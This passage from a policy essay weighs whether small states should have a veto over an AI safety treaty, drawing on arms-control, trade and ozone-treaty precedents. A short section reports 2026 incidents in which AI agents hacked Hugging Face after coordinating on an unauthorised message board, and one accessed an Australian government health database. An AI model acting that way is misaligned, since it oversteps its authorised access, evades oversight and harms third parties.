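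Tran describes three strategies. South Korea delays. Its companies make over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul avoided choosing a side and obtained waivers for Korean factories in China. Singapore cooperates with each power on particular subjects. Much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres, and some companies use its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, as a template. India tries to change the subject of negotiations. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it pushed the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

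Two of these strategies have shown limits. Delay gained Korea time but not security, since Washington announced in 2025 that it would end the Korean waivers and then replaced them with yearly approvals. Singapore's reputation for trustworthy rules didn't keep it off the American list of November 2026. Tran acknowledges that she has only three cases and doesn't claim that a central position leads directly to influence. All three countries are also unusually capable. Haiti, for example, could not certify a frontier model, and South Sudan would not attract a region's data traffic.

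A neutral certifier could still be useful to an AI treaty. If the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres and China won't admit Americans, both might accept inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland. The Singaporean or Swiss government could ask for a say in the treaty in return, and would have a stronger claim than a veto gives it, because the treaty would fail without its inspectors' work.

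Countries with none of these assets can act together. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists sharing sovereignty as one of four options for such states. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studies 327 documents on AI from the African Union, ASEAN and two other forums, and argues that groups like these gain influence by bringing rival powers together, without owning the technology. But official documents are weak evidence of influence, since they record what governments hope to do.

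The climate talks offer better evidence. A bloc of about forty small island states had asked for a 1.5°C limit for years. Before the 2015 Paris conference, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, built a wider coalition that came to include the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C, a commitment Tuvalu had failed to win by objecting at Copenhagen. The wording changed the standard that governments and scientists measured themselves against, though it didn't cut emissions by itself.

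### When refusal protects

The main cases differ in whether the objectors had allies and whether the others could proceed without them.

| Refusal | Allies | Could the others proceed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay Round, 1990–94 | Many, but divided | Yes, by leaving the GATT | Nearly all objectors signed |
| Cancún trade conference, 2003 | About 90 countries | Not within the WTO | Members dropped three of four topics |
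| Copenhagen climate talks, 2009 | A handful | Yes, country by country | The accord spread anyway |
| Cancún climate talks, 2010 | None | Yes, once the chair overruled Bolivia | Bolivia won nothing |
| Trade facilitation, 2014 | A few | Only with difficulty | India secured its food stocks |
| Investment facilitation, 2026 | None by the end | Partly, outside the WTO | Delay, and talks on safeguards |

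Allies helped, but India needed few in 2014 because the customs agreement was worth much more with India in it, whereas Bolivia's participation in 2010 mattered little to anyone. The objectors' alternative to a deal mattered at least as much. The 90 countries at Cancún could manage comfortably without one, and so could the developing countries in the Uruguay Round until two large markets made the old agreement worthless.

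Six famous cases can't establish a general rule, and they leave out any clauses that negotiators quietly dropped for fear of a veto. A trade round can be delayed for ten years, so these cases also can't show how a threat to human life would change the bargaining.

Premise 3 therefore holds for some weak states some of the time. A formal veto protected them when other states wanted their participation and couldn't punish them for refusing. An AI treaty among chip producers would meet neither condition for most small states, because its members could cut off their supply of chips.

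The strictest proposals would give small states more leverage. A cap on frontier training needs inspectors in the few countries with very large data centres. A rule against keeping more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored site needs police, customs officers and courts almost everywhere, including in countries that have never trained a model. The AI powers could adopt such a rule on their own, but they would need those countries' help to enforce it.

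## What one refusal can cost a safety measure

Premise 5 is that a veto prevents more harm than it lets through. Chip controls and trade talks give a fair idea of what weak states can lose under rules they didn't write. The harm a veto lets through is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what a blocked treaty would have done.

In *The Case Against Consent in International Law*, the working paper behind *Against Consent*, the American law professor Andrew Guzman calls international law's present commitment to consent excessive and expects better results from law that depends on it less. If every state can refuse, only changes that leave every state at least as well off can become law. A rule that helps 190 countries a great deal and hurts three a little will fail unless somebody compensates the three.

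Guzman's remedy is mild compared with his diagnosis. In a related draft, *The Consent Problem in International Law*, he proposes that governments give more weight to soft law, meaning formally non-binding standards from international organisations and tribunals. No single state could then block a UN standard for testing frontier models. The hydropower state would be legally free to ignore the standard, but other governments would expect it to comply.

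### The odds of unanimity

Suppose each of the 193 members of the UN has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a safety measure, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them agree is

0.99^193 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the result is about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. For even odds of success, every government would have to be 99.64 per cent likely to agree. A two-thirds majority is far easier to reach. It would pass the measure about 85 per cent of the time even if each state had only a 70 per cent chance of agreeing.

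Governments follow allies, copy neighbours and react to the same news, so unanimity is more likely than in the calculation, which treats their decisions as independent. If the 193 states formed ten blocs whose members always voted together, and each bloc had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree about 60 per cent of the time. Negotiators also rewrite a text until likely objectors can accept it, so a measure that reaches a final decision is more likely to pass than one picked at random.

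Assuming that all states are equally willing overstates the odds of passing a measure that needs every state's agreement. The measure can be no more likely to pass than the least willing government is to agree. If 192 states are certain to agree and one has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the average is about 99.5 per cent. The measure would pass 41 per cent of the time if all 193 states had that average chance, but it passes only 10 per cent of the time with the one reluctant state.

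States do sometimes come close to unanimity when a text requires little of them. Stokel-Walker reports that in 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to more cooperation on AI. The compact isn't binding, but Russia still tried to amend the larger pact that contained it. The General Assembly set the amendment aside by 143 votes to 7.

### Stalled talks on weapons

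One state can block a decision at the Conference on Disarmament, a group of 65 states in Geneva that needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. The conference finished the treaty banning chemical weapons in 1992. In 1996 India blocked its draft nuclear test ban treaty, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly. The conference has not produced a treaty since.

The Conference on Disarmament's main unfinished task is a treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed on a mandate to negotiate it in 1995. In May 2009 they adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to begin, and the talks have not started.

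Pakistan has serious reasons for refusing. India has more fissile material and can make more. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear sales to countries that don't accept full inspections, so India could import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Pakistan had no say in that decision and got no exemption itself. Pakistan believes a treaty that banned only future production would make India's advantage permanent, so it wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well.

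Pakistan could have protected itself by staying out of the treaty, but it blocked the negotiations instead, presumably because a finished treaty would have brought heavy pressure to join. Meanwhile, both arsenals have grown. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2010 that Pakistan had 70 to 90 nuclear warheads and India 60 to 80. Its estimates for 2025 were about 170 and 180. No one knows how much of this growth a treaty would have prevented, because India might not have joined either.

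The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. From 1995 a group open to all parties worked on a protocol that would require countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 210 pages. Some fifty countries had spoken in support when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July. He said it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work.

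The other parties could have signed the protocol among themselves, but it was worth much less to them without the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some were also less keen than they sounded. Iran and Pakistan, for example, had wanted the protocol to loosen the Australia Group's export controls, which Western countries refused to do.

Consensus bodies have come closest to regulating AI in their talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, had declared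 themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group of experts adopted its report on 4 September 2026, its chair said in a United Nations transcript.

The convention's review conference in November could have opened those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, and more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord, not necessarily a binding one, by 2028. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations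 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement".

### Who did the blocking

Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally held every five years, also depend on consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final document because of its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected a final document that expressed concern about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian troops were occupying.

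| Year | Measure | Main objector |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Nuclear test ban, in the Conference on Disarmament | India |
| 2001 | Inspections under the biological weapons convention | United States |
| Since 2009 | Treaty on fissile material | Pakistan |
| 2015 | Final document on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain, Canada |
| 2022 | Final document on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Russia |
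| 2026 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons | Russia |

Great powers led the blocking in four of the six cases. India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, led it in the other two. Pakistan counts as a small state in AI, but it isn't a typical one, and no country like Barbados blocked anything on the list.

This gives defenders of a veto some support, because if weak states rarely obstruct security measures, giving them a veto may do less harm than critics fear. But the same record suggests that requiring consensus mainly protects powerful states. Panama and about a hundred other states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but Russia's refusal blocked negotiations in Geneva.

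Six famous cases are too few to settle the matter, and quieter objectors can hide behind a loud one. Most arms treaties also require very little of a Caribbean island, whereas a strict AI treaty might require a lot, so small states could become more obstructive. Great powers can also do damage without a formal veto. If the biological weapons group had decided by majority, the United States would still have stayed out, so consensus prevented at most a treaty without the Americans, though other countries have made useful arms treaties outside consensus bodies.

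### Whose agreement a measure needs

The economist Scott Barrett offers a way to tell when one refusal matters. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), he classifies global public goods partly by how countries' efforts combine. Some, such as asteroid defence, depend on the single best effort, because one capable country could deflect an asteroid and save everyone. Others, such as a stable climate, depend on the total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Still others, such as the eradication of smallpox, depend on the weakest link. Smallpox could return from any country where it survived, so eradication wasn't complete until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

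AI safety includes goods of all three kinds. If one laboratory found a reliable way to detect when a model deceives its testers, it could publish the method and nobody would need to vote. Slowing the world's overall progress in AI is closer to a total-effort good. If countries with nine tenths of the compute slowed down, the world would get most of the benefit even if a few others didn't join. Preventing havens, where developers can do what other countries forbid, is a weakest-link problem because the hydropower state could undo much of the treaty by hosting one forbidden run.

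A limit on training needs few parties at first. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. A ban on havens needs more parties, but far fewer than all 193 UN members, because most countries can't host a frontier run. Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries in 2025. The table shows how the odds change with the number of states that must agree, again assuming that each decides independently.

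| States that must agree | Each 99% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the United States and China | 98% | 90% |
| 32, the countries with AI data centres | 72% | 19% |
| 128, the parties to the weapons convention | 28% | 0.14% |
| 193, all UN members | 14% | 0.005% |

A universal veto would require every state's consent, as in the last row, even when the first row would be enough for a measure to work. A veto does the most harm in these cases because it lets governments block a measure that doesn't need their participation.

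The number of necessary parties also grows as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third each year, the hydropower state's 10,000 chips could in three years do work that takes 270,000 today. Many more countries could then host that work. People who want a limit therefore have a reason to act early, while a few governments can still make it effective. Small states, however, might do better to wait, because the same trend makes their cooperation more valuable over time.

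In a true weakest-link problem, changing the voting rule does less than critics of consensus hope. In 2003 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped polio vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. Distrust was already high because the drug company Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on sick children there in 1996. Vaccination resumed after about eleven months, with vaccine from Indonesia, a supplier that local leaders trusted. By 2006 polio from northern Nigeria had reached about twenty countries that had previously eliminated it. A majority vote at the World Health Organization could not have got children in Kano vaccinated. Inspectors in the hydropower state would likewise need that state's help, or enough pressure to obtain it, however the other states had voted.

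### What two governments managed

Agreement is easier between two parties, as recent talks between the United States and China suggest. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that their countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week, both governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By contrast, the autonomous weapons talks had taken three years to produce elements of an instrument whose type was left unspecified.

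The follow-up has been less impressive. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

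The main AI result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks but doesn't mention the channel. No news report up to early December described a formal session of the November dialogue or a working alert system.

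Two parties can therefore agree quickly, but they may not agree on much. In early October, days after accepting the channel, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). For now, the United States has the most important veto, even without a voting rule that grants it one. If Washington doesn't want a limit on training, there will be no effective limit, whether or not Barbados supports one.

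In his call to "pace the frontier", Dario Amodei tries to get around reluctant governments by starting with the companies. He wants developers to slow down until safety research and independent oversight can catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have backed the idea but have not helped work out the details. The plan doesn't need any state's consent, but if each of the four companies will slow down only when the other three do, any one of them can stop it by carrying on. If each company had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, all four would do so about 66 per cent of the time. Chinese developers would still be outside the plan.

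A small group can also ignore everyone else's interests. The American and Chinese statements don't include a promise to warn any other country about an incident, even if it happens in that country.

### Damage in countries without laboratories

The AI incidents of 2026 show why other countries might want such a warning. In July, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems built to carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of a brief by the UN's scientific panel. Developers around the world download open models from Hugging Face, so an attack on it threatens one of the cheaper ways for small states to get access to AI.

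On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no leading AI laboratory. It can regulate its own companies, but it can't supervise how an American developer tests its agents in the United States. The power to reject other countries' rules would not have helped Australia, because its problem was a lack of rules elsewhere.

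These incidents suggest that much of the harm from blocking a safety measure could fall on countries without frontier developers. A rule that made companies contain their agents during testing would mostly constrain American and Chinese firms but protect hospitals and ministries everywhere. Under a universal veto, Australia could get that protection only if 192 other governments allowed it. On the day of the Australian disclosure, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the threat was one "that none can contain alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

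Neither incident was a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how much harm a delayed measure would allow. They are better evidence of who bears the risk. They also support one of the small states' demands, to help write the rules for technology that can reach them without their consent.

### When a warning has to stay secret

Some safety measures can't wait for a conference, and asking every state's permission could make the danger worse. On 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says that the public faces no immediate threat and that newer American encryption standards, designed to resist quantum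 computers, are not affected.

If they had needed the consent of every affected state before deciding how to respond, they would have had to brief all 193 governments, since all of them use cryptography. If each government had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the method before the repairs were done, the chance of a leak would have been about 86 per cent, by the same arithmetic that makes unanimity so unlikely. With only two governments, it would have been about 2 per cent.

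Early disclosure to one government puts the others at a disadvantage. The National Security Agency helps protect American networks but also intercepts foreign communications. Until other countries replace the vulnerable systems, they have to trust that the agency isn't using the weaknesses against them. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No rule entitles Barbados to the same briefing, and a small government may need years to replace its systems.

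States could deal with most of this by agreeing on a procedure in advance. It could require whoever finds such a weakness to tell every government at the same time which systems to replace and by when, while keeping the method secret. Because governments would already have consented to the procedure, nobody would have to ask them again during an emergency. The procedure's main advantage is that officials can act before attackers find the same flaw, and a veto over each new response would remove that advantage.

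Slower dangers raise a similar problem, because limits on training need regular revision as methods improve. A former adviser to Kenya's UN mission told Stokel-Walker that the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance will not come up for review until 2027 or 2028.

### A break-even comparison

Premise 5 held only if p × R > q × S, where R is the harm from an unfair rule, S is the harm that a useful measure would prevent, and p and q are the chances that a veto stops each. For a measure that the veto delays but doesn't kill, S is roughly

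yearly risk removed × size of the catastrophe × years of delay,

and R is

yearly loss from the unfair rule × years it lasts.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a training limit would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. A small state's veto delays the limit by three years. The delay therefore costs, on average,

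0.001 × $100 trillion × 3 = $300 billion.

Without the veto, the limit would come with unfair restrictions on chips that cost developing countries $20 billion a year for ten years:

$20 billion × 10 = $200 billion.

If the veto is certain to cause the delay and remove the restrictions, it does more harm than good. But changing just one estimate can reverse this result.

| Estimate changed | Cost of the delay | Cost of the unfair rule | Does the veto do more good than harm? |
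|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 billion | $200 billion | No |
| The limit removes 0.05 points of risk a year | $150 billion | $200 billion | Yes |
| The delay lasts one year | $100 billion | $200 billion | Yes |
| The unfair rule lasts 20 years | $300 billion | $400 billion | Yes |
| The delay lasts 17 years, like the fissile material talks | $1,700 billion | $200 billion | No |
| The limit removes 1 point of risk a year | $3,000 billion | $200 billion | No |

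With a three-year delay and the original restrictions, the break-even point is a risk reduction of about 0.067 percentage points a year, or one in 1,500. Careful people's estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by far more than that. Someone who thinks a training limit would remove one percentage point of risk a year should reject the veto even if the unfair restrictions lasted a century, while someone who thinks it would remove one in 100,000 should accept a veto even if it caused a very long delay.

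The result also depends on the two probabilities. The record of the security bodies suggests that a small state's refusal would seldom be what stops a measure, so q might be one in five, which reduces the expected cost of the delay to $60 billion. But p is probably also low, because the AI powers can impose the same chip restrictions through national law. If the veto has a one in ten chance of removing them, its expected benefit is $20 billion, still less than its expected cost. The veto would need a 30 per cent chance of removing the restrictions to break even.

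Counting in dollars understates what poor people lose, since $100 matters much more to a family in Haiti than to one in California. If each dollar that developing countries lose counts five times, the unfair restrictions count as a $1 trillion loss. But the same adjustment must apply to the catastrophe, since most of its victims would live in developing countries too. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each year of delay would cause about eight million deaths on average at the original level of risk, and no chip restriction could plausibly do comparable harm.

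All of this assumes that the measure reduces risk. A training limit could drive developers into secret facilities, or leave two governments in control of the most powerful systems with nobody able to restrain them. If the limit increased risk overall, delaying it would be a benefit, and the case for the veto would no longer depend on how unfair the rule was.

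## Decision rules between a universal veto and imposition

According to premise 4, no weaker rule protects weak states as well as a veto does. If that is false, weak states can be equally well protected without the risk that one government blocks a measure everybody needs. Existing treaties contain several weaker rules. Each can be judged partly by whether an AI power could use it to impose something on other states, and whether a single state could use it to block a useful measure.

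### Treaties without the objectors

Governments that can't persuade an objector can leave the consensus body and write a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its limits on landmines but couldn't agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban treaty. They agreed on the text in Oslo, under rules that let them adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The United States stayed out after the others refused the changes it wanted, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. In December, 122 states signed.

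Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After the parties to the same convention failed to open negotiations on them in November 2006, Norway started its own. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin.

The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The landmine ban still did a lot of good. The legal trade in mines almost ended, and recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013, although casualties have since risen. War has strained both treaties. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

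When willing states leave a consensus body to write their own treaty, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty, no holdout can block it, and it binds only the states that join. But a country that clears its own mines protects its people even if the United States doesn't join, whereas a cap on AI training would restrain hardly anyone without the United States and China. Chip-producing states could also leave the consensus body and agree among themselves to cut off outsiders' chip supply, so the weakest states would be no safer than before.

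Small states could do more with rules they can enforce at home. A hundred of them could agree to admit only AI models that an independent evaluator had tested, and developers who wanted customers in those countries would have a reason to comply.

### A majority on each side

The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) faced a problem much like that of a training cap. As scientists learned more about the ozone layer, the parties had to tighten limits on chemicals they had already agreed to control. They must first try to reach consensus on a change. If that fails, they can adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that voted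 against it.

Roughly 50 of the parties are not developing countries, so about 25 of them can block a change if all vote. Neither the United States nor India can block one alone. Neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group. The parties have always agreed on these changes without a vote, but an objector bargains differently when it knows that the others could proceed without it.

The original rule gave poor countries less influence. It required two thirds of the votes, from parties that together used at least half of the controlled chemicals, and rich countries used most of them. The parties replaced this rule with the double majority in 1990. The same amendment, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, created a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. Rich countries finance the fund, both groups have balanced representation on its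 executive committee, and it spends money in a country only with that country's agreement. It has paid out more than $4 billion.

China and India joined the Protocol in 1991 and 1992, only after the other countries had agreed to the fund and the new voting rule. They had no veto, but they had about two billion people between them, many of whom would soon be buying refrigerators. Being exempt from the rules while they stayed out gave them enough leverage, because the treaty would have failed without them. Haiti has benefited from these terms ever since, though it could never have won them itself.

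The Protocol also let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person delay compliance for ten years. If a developing country can't comply because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived, it can notify the other parties, who may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

Members can use the double majority only to change the limits on chemicals already on the list. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. An AI treaty could divide decisions the same way, letting a double majority lower the ceiling on training compute but requiring each state's consent to any new kind of duty. The treaty would also need a floor below which the majority could not lower the ceiling. Sixteen H100s, which a university can afford, can perform 10^22 operations in about eighteen days, so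 a majority that lowered the ceiling that far would regulate universities without any amendment.

An outvoted party may leave the Montreal Protocol after its first four years, on one year's notice. The remaining parties must then stop trading in the controlled chemicals with it, unless they make an exception under Article 4(8) for outsiders that obey the limits and report their data. Sanctions can therefore depend on whether a country complies, not only on whether it has joined. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, the hydropower state could stay out and still buy chips if it respected the cap and admitted inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would close the chip trade to all outsiders. The Montreal approach would still put pressure on the state to follow a rule it didn't accept, but it wouldn't require the state to recognise the treaty's council.

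The ozone problem was easier to address than AI partly because companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a frontier developer has no substitute for a large training run. The American government therefore had little to lose from a strict ozone treaty and pushed for one.

### Votes for donors and votes for interests

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) funds environmental projects in developing countries. Its 1994 voting rule was a compromise between donors, who wanted votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the World Bank, and developing countries, which wanted one vote per state. Under GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), its 32-member Council seeks consensus, and any member may call a vote if consensus appears impossible. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent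 of participating countries and of countries that have given 60 per cent of total contributions.

Some 75 of the roughly 185 participants in the Global Environment Facility (GEF) can together block a decision, as can a few large donors. This is reasonable for a fund, because donors who lost a vote could stop paying. It would work less well for a training cap. If votes were weighted by computing power, and the United States had the three-quarters share that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, it would be the only country with a veto. The GEF also requires consensus to change its founding text, so neither the large donors nor the other participants can change it alone.

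The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, protects particular interests more directly. Most industrial countries had refused to join the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its mining rules. By July 1994 only 61 states had ratified it, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). That month governments rewrote the mining rules to persuade the industrial countries to join, and the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994)).

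The Authority's Council has 36 members. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), four come from the largest consumers of the minerals found in the seabed, four from the largest investors in seabed mining, and four from the main exporters of the same minerals from land. Each group is a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. When consensus fails, a decision of substance generally needs two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three countries in a four-member chamber can therefore stop a decision, but one can't. UNCLOS Debate, a website about the convention, traces the idea to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration.

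For mining plans the default is reversed. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does nothing for a set period, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead. Two supporters in a four-member chamber can therefore save a plan that nearly everyone else opposes. An AI treaty that applied this default to large training runs would be very permissive, whatever majority it required, while one that kept every run on hold until members approved it would be very strict.

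The 1994 agreement reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy, the United States, which has never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The chambers give small groups good protection against each other, but they can't restrain a great power that doesn't join.

### Consent from those who bear the burden

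Another approach is to require consent only from states on which a rule places a special burden, most obviously by listing them in the treaty. The nuclear test ban of 1996, which India had blocked in Geneva, names 44 states with nuclear reactors or research programmes. All 44 must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years later, nine have not ratified it, including the United States, China, Russia and India, so the treaty is still not in force.

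It would be better to let a state refuse the burdens a rule places on it, but not block the rest of the rule. The hydropower state couldn't stop the cap, but it could refuse to have inspectors on its soil or to close its data centre. This passes the spoiler test for most rules. It fails for havens, because a state that can refuse to close its data centre can host the training above the cap that the treaty has to prevent.

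In those cases, the state could have a right to compensation instead of a right to refuse. Similarly, when a government takes land for a railway, the owner can't keep the land, but a court can decide what it was worth. An international tribunal could value a data centre fairly easily, but it could not easily value a country's lost chance to build an AI industry or its new dependence on the states that kept their AI industries.

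### Reasons, review and an end date

Weak states could also rely on procedure. For example, when the Security Council began listing suspected al-Qaeda supporters, banks froze their money, and the people listed had no way to learn why or to appeal. After European judges objected, the Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to hear appeals. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or one member refers the case to the full Council. In the office's first decade, the committee never overruled such a recommendation.

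A similar office could hear appeals from countries that an AI treaty's members have cut off from chips. The members would have to give reasons, and the restriction would end unless they all agreed to continue it. No single government could keep a restriction in place, though any of them could delay its removal by referring the case to a higher body. But the AI powers would have to accept the office first, and the United States has not accepted anything like it for its own export controls.

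An end date gives weak states leverage at regular intervals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. The other parties agreed without a vote, in return for promises about disarmament and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Twenty years later, a conference on the Middle East zone still hadn't been held, and those states could no longer use the treaty's expiry as leverage. A training cap that expired every five years unless renewed would preserve that leverage. If a double majority could renew it, no single state could end it by refusing, but members would still risk losing a useful limit if a renewal vote failed.

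### Taking a veto from a great power

Taking away a veto that a great power already has is much harder. The United States tried in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect countries for secret plants. States that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

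Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, inspections would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union had some reason for suspicion. American allies would have outvoted it in the new authority, and the plan would have stopped its research while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge to build more. The Soviet Union was also building a bomb in secret, and its physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. On 30 December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948 and tested a bomb in 1949.

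Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American draft, thought the punishment clause was a mistake because only a war could punish a great power, and a voting rule wouldn't decide whether other countries fought one. Similarly, a majority could outlaw an American or Chinese AI training run, but it couldn't stop the run by voting.

Gromyko's complaint about the order of events may be more useful to drafters. Pakistan's warning about technological exclusion raises the same objection, that the AI powers would keep what they had built while everyone else promised not to build it. Other states would find a treaty easier to trust if it opened the AI powers' data centres to inspection first.

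### Who decides in the AI bodies and proposals

The United Nations' AI bodies are the most inclusive and the weakest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet once a year, and a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An AI power thus failed to block a UN decision on AI, but the decision bound nobody. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, drawing thousands of participants and covering four groups of topics, according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN transcript of its opening. The Dialogue can't adopt a treaty, and because every UN member can attend, there are no outsiders to penalise.

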